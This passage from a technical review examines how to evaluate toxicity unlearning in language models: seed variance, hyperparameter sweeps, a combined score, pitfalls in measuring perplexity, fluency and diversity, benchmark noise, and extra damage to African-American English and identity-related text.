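where $\sigma_{\text{text}}$ is the sampling error of one trained model's score. Generating more texts reduces only that part.

Suppose retraining with different random seeds shifted the toxic share by a standard deviation of one percentage point. The gap between GPT-2 Large and its negated-vector version would fall from 5.5 standard errors to 3.2, with no seed variation counted for GPT-2 Large because it isn't retrained. The gap between the negated-vector version and non-toxic training would fall from 2.0 standard errors to 0.7. Ilharco and colleagues tested seeds only on image models, where they made little difference, and warned that language models might vary more.

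If the control and the full method use the same seeds, their runs can be paired here as well. With so few runs, the usual threshold of two standard errors is too lenient. A paired test needs a mean difference of 4.3 standard errors with three seeds and 2.8 with five.

### Comparing runs along a sweep

The weight on the retained-data term can change the result as much as the choice of method. Atil and colleagues' training procedure produced weights of 78 for Mistral-7B, 43 for Llama3.1-8B, 5.7 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.41 for Olmo3-7B. If these are roughly right, a fixed weight of 5 would suit Qwen but protect Mistral too little and restrain unlearning in Olmo too much.

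These four α values may not be the best ones. The procedure adjusted α to lower the total loss, and neither term in this method can be negative, so for any given model a smaller α lowers the total whether or not it improves the balance. The spread among the values is a good reason to test several weights, but not a reason to copy these four.

Published comparisons often adjust the weight for some methods but not others. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues varied the NPO weight from 0.2 to 0.8 across their three models but kept RMU's at 0.95. A poor result for RMU could be partly due to that setting.

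A sweep runs the full method at several values of the unlearning weight, usually spaced by a constant factor, and records toxicity and held-out perplexity for each. The retained-data-only run has no such weight, but its learning rate or number of steps can be varied instead. In this invented example, the starting model has a toxicity of 50 and a perplexity of 28.

| Run | Setting | Toxicity | Perplexity |
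|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | α = 0.1 | 10 | 34 |
| Full method | α = 1 | 15 | 30 |
| Full method | α = 10 | 27 | 28.5 |
| Retained-data-only run | lower learning rate | 46 | 29 |
| Retained-data-only run | higher learning rate | 42 | 31 |

The target objective appears to contribute from 15 to 36 points, depending on which two rows an experimenter compares. At a perplexity of 30, the full method scores 15, and a straight line between the control's two results gives 44, so the gap is 29. This comparison measures how much toxicity each approach removes for the same damage to general prediction, which the exact control with matched settings does not.

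Ilharco and colleagues' image experiments show why a whole curve is more informative than one point. As they scaled up a negated task vector, accuracy on the images to be forgotten initially fell faster than accuracy on ImageNet. With random vectors, the two fell roughly together, and no scale produced strong forgetting with little damage, so the random vectors' failure was not due to one unlucky setting. If two curves cross, the ranking depends on how much damage the experimenter will accept, and a paper should state that limit before comparing the methods.

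Reporting the lowest toxicity score from a sweep also makes a method look better than it is, because the lowest score is partly luck. Among 20 settings with the same true toxicity, the lowest measured score will on average be 1.9 standard errors too low. If 1.8% of texts are toxic and each setting is scored on 1,000 texts, that is 0.8 percentage points, almost as large as the gap between the negated vector and non-toxic training. Experimenters can avoid this bias by choosing the setting on one set of prompts and reporting toxicity on another.

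### A combined score

Atil and colleagues call their combined score S-unlearning. With toxicity U between 0 and 1, and accuracy R on MMLU, a four-option exam on which guessing earns 0.25,

$$S=(1-U)\times\frac{R-0.25}{0.75},$$

where the second factor cannot fall below zero. A model with a toxicity of 0.40 and an accuracy of 0.625 scores 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30. A model that has lost all its exam knowledge scores zero however polite it is, so the score penalises one form of collapse.

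The same gain in S can come from lower toxicity or higher accuracy. In the example, S rises to 0.35 if toxicity falls to 0.30 and accuracy doesn't change, or if accuracy rises to 0.6875 and toxicity stays at 0.40, even though the model is then no less toxic. A given drop in toxicity also raises S more in a model that scores higher on the exam, so gains in S are hard to compare across models.

The probe-based method raised S from 0.34 to 0.43 on Llama, from 0.32 to 0.34 on Mistral, from 0.43 to 0.45 on Qwen and from 0.32 to 0.35 on Olmo. With the second factor at 0.50, a gain of 0.02 would mean that toxicity fell by four percentage points. If about a third of the answers to the 1,199 prompts were toxic, this fall would be only about two standard errors, before accounting for any variation between seeds.

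S also can't show which loss term produced a gain. Suppose the starting model scores 0.30 and the full method scores 0.35. If a run trained only on the retained data also scored 0.35, the target objective would have added nothing to S. If that run scored 0.30, the target objective would have added the whole 0.05 gain. Even then, the full method's higher score could come from lower toxicity or better exam results, so toxicity and accuracy need to be reported separately for each run.

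## Measuring perplexity and general language quality

A model can keep its exam accuracy, get a low toxicity score and still write badly. Most papers check for this with perplexity, but they use the word for four different measurements, so a rise in perplexity can be a sign of damage or the intended result, depending on the measurement.

### Four measurements with one name

| Text | Model that predicts it | Good result | Published example |
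|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral held-out text | Edited model | Close to the starting model | REPO: 28.0 to 28.2 |
| Retained continuations | Edited model | Close to the starting model | REPO: largely unchanged |
| Toxic continuations | Edited model | A clear rise | REPO: 18.1 to 70.8 |
| The edited model's own output | A separate, fixed model | Close to the starting model, with similar diversity | Quark: 11.3 to 12.5 |

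The REPO figures are for GPT-2 small and the Quark figures for GPT-2 Large.

It can be unclear which kind of perplexity a paper reports. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues describe RMU's figure of 2,080 as perplexity on "negative generations". This sounds like output perplexity but is probably perplexity on toxic continuations, because the starting model's figure for "negative generations" is 18.2, almost the same as its perplexity on toxic continuations. *Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification* (2025) avoids this problem by giving separate tables for toxic training text, toxic test text and neutral test text.

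Perplexity on **retained continuations** needs careful interpretation because the model trains on them. A KL anchor should keep this perplexity near its original value, while cross-entropy lowers it. If it falls in a run trained only on retained data, that shows the training worked, but not that the model writes better. Perplexity on held-out retained pairs is more informative.

There is no agreed target for perplexity on toxic continuations, and it can't replace a toxicity score because a large rise doesn't guarantee safer output. Yao and colleagues applied gradient ascent to OPT-1.3B and found that the model's loss on the harmful answers had passed 60 after about 200 batches. It still gave harmful answers at that point and stopped only after about 1,000 batches. The model had probably learned to avoid the particular answers in the forget set before it stopped producing others like them.

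### Converting perplexity to loss

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the same rise in points means different things at different starting values. Taking the logarithm of the ratio gives the change in loss:

$$\Delta L=\ln\frac{\text{perplexity after}}{\text{perplexity before}}.$$

The result is in nats per token, where a nat is the unit of loss when using the natural logarithm. The last column below shows how the change affects the geometric mean probability of the actual next token.

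| Comparison | Perplexity | Change in loss | Probability multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| REPO, WikiText-2 | 28.0 to 28.2 | 0.007 | 0.99 |
| REPO's cross-entropy control, WikiText-2 | 28.0 to 45.8 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Training on non-toxic comments, WikiText-103 | 16.4 to 17.2 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| REPO, toxic continuations | 18.1 to 70.8 | 1.36 | 0.26 |
| RMU, toxic continuations | 18.2 to 2,080 | 4.74 | 0.01 |

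In tests by Ilharco and colleagues, unedited GPT-2 Small had a perplexity of 25.2 and unedited GPT-2 Large had 16.4, a gap of 0.43 nats in log perplexity. The control for REPO got worse by slightly more than that, which is comparable to the loss in general prediction from replacing a model with one several times smaller.

Limits on acceptable damage should also be set in nats. Ilharco and colleagues allowed perplexity to rise by 0.5 points, which is 0.02 nats for GPT-2 Small and 0.03 for GPT-2 Large. For a Llama 2 model with a perplexity of 7.9, the same limit would allow a rise of 0.06 nats, three times as much as for GPT-2 Small.

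To combine results from several texts, experimenters should average the losses and then convert that average to perplexity. Three equally long texts with perplexities of 10, 10 and 1,000 have a combined perplexity of 46, whereas averaging the perplexities directly gives 340.

### Tokenisers and context windows

Perplexity is an average per token, so it depends on how a model's tokeniser divides the text. Suppose two models each give a 100-byte passage a total probability of $e^{-60}$. If one tokeniser divides the passage into 20 tokens, the perplexity is $e^{3}$, or 20.1. If the other divides it into 30, the perplexity is $e^{2}$, or 7.4. The second model looks much better although both predicted the passage equally well.

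Dividing the loss by the length in bytes removes this difference:

$$\text{bits per byte}=\frac{\text{total loss in nats}}{\text{bytes}\times\ln 2}.$$

Both models in the example score 0.87. In *Paloma*, a benchmark of perplexity across many kinds of text, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) use bits per byte to compare models with different vocabularies. They still prefer a shared vocabulary, because the vocabulary determines which token sequences are possible, and counting bytes only partly corrects for that.

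Unlearning normally doesn't change the tokeniser, so perplexities from the runs of one experiment are comparable. GPT-2 small's perplexity of 28.0 is not directly comparable with the 7.2 that Xie and colleagues measured for LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, because the two models' tokens cover different amounts of text. For the same reason, changes in nats per token are not strictly comparable between them.

Perplexity also depends on how a text is split to fit the model's context window. GPT-2 can read at most 1,024 tokens at once, so longer texts must be processed in pieces. If the pieces don't overlap, the model predicts the start of each one with almost no context. Overlapping them gives the model earlier text as context for the tokens being scored. Hugging Face's guide *Perplexity of fixed-length models* reports that GPT-2 Large has a perplexity of 19.44 on WikiText-2 without overlap and 16.44 when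 the window advances 512 tokens at a time.

The two measurements of the same model differ by 0.17 nats, more than three times the 0.05 nats by which GPT-2 Large worsened when Ilharco and colleagues trained it on non-toxic comments. If an experimenter took the starting model's figure from a paper that used overlapping windows and measured the edited model without overlap, a harmless edit would seem damaging.

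Matching the window may not be enough to make perplexities comparable across papers. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, tried to reduce toxicity by deleting neurons and followed the evaluation procedure of Ilharco and colleagues. Their unedited GPT-2 Large scored 18.0 on WikiText-103, compared with 16.4 in the earlier paper. That paper did not specify how many tokens to use, so they used about 100,000, and a different sample may explain the gap. Deleting neurons raised perplexity to 18.5, which is 0.03 nats above their own baseline but would be 0.12 above the published one.

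The REPO paper has a similar discrepancy. Its tables give GPT-2 small a WikiText-2 perplexity of 28.0 before unlearning and 28.2 after, but the text describes the two as virtually equal and gives 23.6. The gap between the text and the tables is again about 0.17 nats. A different window could explain it, but the toxicity score quoted with the 23.6 also differs from the tables, so both figures may come from another run.

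### What held-out perplexity can miss

A model's behaviour can change greatly while its held-out perplexity barely changes. When Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments to make their toxic vector, toxic outputs became about twelve times as common, but WikiText-103 perplexity rose only from 16.4 to 16.6, or 0.01 nats. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments raised perplexity four times as much, so the far more toxic model would seem better preserved if perplexity were the only measure.

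A perplexity test is easier for a model than writing. In the test, the model predicts each word from human-written text, but when it writes, it has to continue from its own earlier words, so one mistake can lead to another. A model can therefore predict Wikipedia fairly well and still get stuck repeating itself or drift off topic when it writes.

Averaging can hide severe damage in a small part of the test set. If the loss rises by 2 nats on 2% of the tokens and doesn't change elsewhere, the average rises by 0.04 nats. An overall perplexity of 28.0 would become 29.1, but perplexity on the affected tokens would increase more than sevenfold.

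Magnusson and colleagues built Paloma to expose such differences. It covers 546 domains of English text and code, including individual Reddit forums and programming languages. In one case, a model had a perplexity of 391,171 on a collection of scientific papers and 14 on another collection with overlapping content. They attribute such gaps to differences in how the collectors had processed the text. An unlearning experiment doesn't need all 546 domains, but testing on dialogue, news and forum posts as well as Wikipedia would make damage limited to certain kinds of text easier to see.

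Magnusson and colleagues found that a small part of the vocabulary accounts for most of the loss, so common tokens can hide damage. Pochinkov and Schoots therefore also measure how often the model correctly predicts tokens other than the 50 most common, which include "the" and the comma. This gives more weight to the words that carry a text's meaning.

### Fluency and diversity

Output perplexity tests the model's own writing, but the result depends on which model does the scoring. Lu and colleagues used GPT2-XL. Yao and colleagues used the starting model, which tends to give high probability to text like its own, so their measure penalises any change of style as well as bad writing. *UniDetox* (2025), which detoxifies models by training them on a specially generated dataset, used LLaMA2-7B. This was also one of the models it detoxified, so text from the detoxified version may have received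 lower perplexity because it resembled the scorer's own.

Yao and colleagues describe their fluency score as a perplexity, but their value for Llama 2 is 0.799, and perplexity can't be below 1. The scores are probably losses, in which case the 2.655 for OPT-1.3B corresponds to a perplexity of 14.2.

Output perplexity is misleading when the text is repetitive. If a model keeps repeating one character and the scorer gives each repeat a probability of 0.99, the perplexity is 1.01, a far better score than human writing gets. Yao and colleagues therefore report "not meaningful" instead of a score when a single repeated character makes up more than 80% of the text. On the harmful prompts from their forget set, this happened in four of six unlearning runs.

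Fluency scores can miss milder repetition. The OPT-1.3B control trained on books became more repetitive than the starting model, but its fluency score hardly changed, from 2.655 to 2.687.

Papers measure diversity in several ways. Yao and colleagues count unique tokens, while Lu and colleagues count distinct sequences of two or three words and divide by the length of the text. *Erasing Without Remembering* (2025) uses the entropy of those sequences,

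$$-\sum_k f(k)\log_2 f(k),$$

where f(k) is the share of all sequences that are sequence k. A text with 64 different word pairs, each used once, scores 6 bits, and a text that repeats one pair scores zero. Confusingly, the paper calls this measure "Fluency", with higher values better. For Lu and colleagues, fluency means output perplexity, and lower values are better.

All these measures depend on text length. Longer texts reuse more words, which lowers the share of distinct ones, but they can also contain more different sequences, which raises the entropy. Every run should therefore generate the same number of tokens with the same sampling settings. Experimenters should also report how often a model stops early, since an edited model may produce little or no text instead of repeating itself.

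High diversity doesn't prove that writing is good. When Yao and colleagues ran "GA" on Llama 2, the output became mostly blanks and nonsense, but the share of unique tokens rose from 36% to 95% because unrelated fragments contain few repeats. Output perplexity can often detect such gibberish, while diversity can detect loops that perplexity can miss.

Human judgements of fluency can differ from perplexity. In the comparison by Lu and colleagues, the output of DAPT, which trains only on non-toxic text, had two and a half times the perplexity of Quark's, a gap of 0.9 nats. Yet raters saw little difference, judging Quark's text more fluent than DAPT's in 23% of comparisons and less fluent in 18%. DAPT's output may have been in a style to which GPT2-XL assigns lower probability.

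A language model can judge answers when human raters are too expensive. *Learning What to Forget* uses a judge to compare the unlearned and original models' answers to ordinary instructions, and reports how often it picks the unlearned model's answer. A win rate near 50% is expected, and one far below that indicates that unlearning damaged the model. A rate above 50% doesn't count as a success, since it could come from noise in the judge.

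These checks are necessary for every model, because the same method and settings can produce readable text from one model and badly damage another. In *UniDetox*, negating a toxic vector with a scale of 0.14 led to an output perplexity of 26 for OPT-6.7B, 73 for LLaMA2-7B and 276 for Falcon-7B.

### What task benchmarks can detect

Multiple-choice exams test whether a model still has its general knowledge, but they may not detect damage to its writing. On MMLU, evaluators usually compare the probabilities of four answer options, so the model never has to write a sentence. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues tested six versions of Gemma-2B.

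| Gemma-2B | MMLU accuracy | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.418 | 0.486 |
| REPO | 0.422 | 0.215 |
| DPO | 0.422 | 0.244 |
| NPO | 0.423 | 0.439 |
| Circuit Breakers | 0.418 | 0.412 |
| RMU | 0.411 | 0.356 |

The whole range is 1.2 percentage points, although the methods changed the model's output by very different amounts. This is good evidence that none of them erased much exam knowledge, but it can't show which of them left the model able to hold a conversation.

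The exam is even less useful for weak models. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues left out the GPT-2 models because small models score close to the 25% expected from guessing, so their scores can barely fall. The retained-data-only control, which had the largest rise in perplexity, used GPT-2 small and therefore has no informative exam result.

Scores on small benchmarks can change a lot by chance. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) compares two versions of an unlearning method on 13 measures of knowledge, mathematics, coding and other skills. The largest decline was 3.7 points on HumanEval, but this coding test has only 164 problems, so the decline was just 0.67 standard errors. Eight measures improved, also by small amounts. The paper treats gains and losses alike and concludes that the model's abilities were preserved, not improved.

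HumanEval scores have a standard error of about 5.5 points, so the benchmark could easily miss a real loss of five points. A developer who considers such a loss unacceptable needs a benchmark with more problems.

Multiple-choice exams such as MMLU can detect a complete collapse. When Pochinkov and Schoots deleted too many neurons from Llama 2 7B, its MMLU accuracy fell to 0% and its perplexity rose above 100,000. None of the model's garbled texts crossed the toxicity threshold, so it would have received a perfect score on toxicity rate alone. Benchmarks should also include tasks that require written answers, such as following instructions or explaining a calculation, to detect much milder damage.

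### Damage to particular groups

Damage can also fall mainly on the language of particular groups. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, compared four ways of detoxifying GPT-2 Medium:

- DAPT fine-tuned the model on non-toxic comments.
- PPLM adjusted its activations during generation.
- GeDi combined its predictions with those of a smaller model.
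- An output filter chose the least toxic of ten texts.

All four methods relied on toxicity labels from Civil Comments. The researchers measured perplexity on non-toxic tweets in African-American English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary, and on equivalent tweets in what they call White-aligned English. They also collected 1,000 non-toxic tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". They left the output filter out of the perplexity test because it doesn't change the model's predictions.

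Detoxification raised perplexity on all the non-toxic tweets, but by a larger factor on those that were in African-American English or mentioned minority identities. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on White-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on tweets with identity words. Stronger detoxification widened the gap. The model's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-aligned English before detoxification, and almost 400 times as high at GeDi's strongest tested setting.

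Part of the overall rise probably came from training on news-site comments and testing on tweets, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. That would affect both dialects, though perhaps not equally. Comparing the change for each group separates the extra harm from the general damage:

$$\text{extra loss}=\ln\frac{\text{group perplexity after}}{\text{group perplexity before}}-\ln\frac{\text{comparison perplexity after}}{\text{comparison perplexity before}}.$$

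This difference is ln 4.3 − ln 2.1, or 0.72 nats, for PPLM and identity words, and about 4.9 nats for the strongest GeDi setting and African-American English. Subtracting the comparison group's change also avoids attributing the original threefold gap to detoxification.

Each model also continued the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect for 30 tokens, and three crowdworkers per example compared the result with a continuation from the original GPT-2. All four methods reduced toxicity, but quality was consistently lower after prompts in African-American English. The largest drop was in staying on topic, where raters preferred GeDi's text only half as often for African-American English as for White-aligned English.

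Xu and colleagues attribute the harm to the labels. Annotators unfamiliar with the dialect often mistake it for abuse. Many toxic comments also target minorities, so the names of those groups become associated with toxicity.

No one appears to have published a repeat of this perplexity test on current models. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) comes closest, but it measures how models adapt their answers to dialect. It found that an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B adapted its style to African-American English more strongly than the safeguarded version, with reading-ease scores 11% higher. Safety training may therefore reduce one kind of bias, but unlearning could still increase another. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) examines bias against African-American language in reward models, which supply the training signal in much safety training. The risk that Xu and colleagues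 identified is therefore still plausible, but its size in current models is unknown.

Paloma makes the test fairly easy to run because its test set includes tweets in both dialects, with about 360,000 tokens of each. An automatic method based on location and census data assigned the dialect labels, so some will be wrong. Magnusson and colleagues also warn that predicting a community's language better does not necessarily mean serving that community better, which is a good reason to add human ratings.

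### The same tests for every run

The group tests are as necessary for the retained-data-only run as for the full method. DAPT has no target objective, so the dialect gap that Xu and colleagues found for it came from training on "clean" text alone. Their comments had gone through a biased labelling process, but retained data can underrepresent a dialect without one. Wikipedia, for example, contains very little African-American English, so cross-entropy training on it could make a model worse at the dialect even if no classifier had chosen the articles.

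Without a run that trains only on the retained data, a reader would attribute all of the harm to the target objective and might try to fix it by weakening that objective. If the retained data caused most of the harm, broadening that data would be the better remedy. With a KL anchor, the retained-data-only run leaves the starting model unchanged, so it can't cause any harm. The anchor may still fail to protect dialects absent from the retained text once the target objective starts to change the model.

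The table below continues the invented four-run example, with the full method at α = 1 and the control at its higher learning rate. The last column is the extra loss on African-American English relative to White-aligned English, and each further group would need its own column. The retained-data-only run accounts for 0.25 of the full method's 0.30 nats of extra loss, so the target objective adds only 0.05. The control's exam accuracy has not dropped, but its text is less diverse. The forget-only run has the lowest toxicity and output perplexity, but every other column shows that it has collapsed.

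A published version should also specify the classifier, the scoring model, the held-out corpora, the context window size and overlap, the sampling settings, and the length of the generated text.

| Run | Toxicity | Held-out perplexity | Output perplexity | Distinct word pairs | Task accuracy | Extra group loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50 | 28 | 14 | 0.85 | 42% | 0 |
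| Retained-data-only run | 42 | 31 | 13 | 0.76 | 42% | 0.25 |
| Forget-only run | 5 | 900 | 2 | 0.10 | 26% | 1.90 |
| Full method | 15 | 30 | 15 | 0.83 | 41% | 0.30 |
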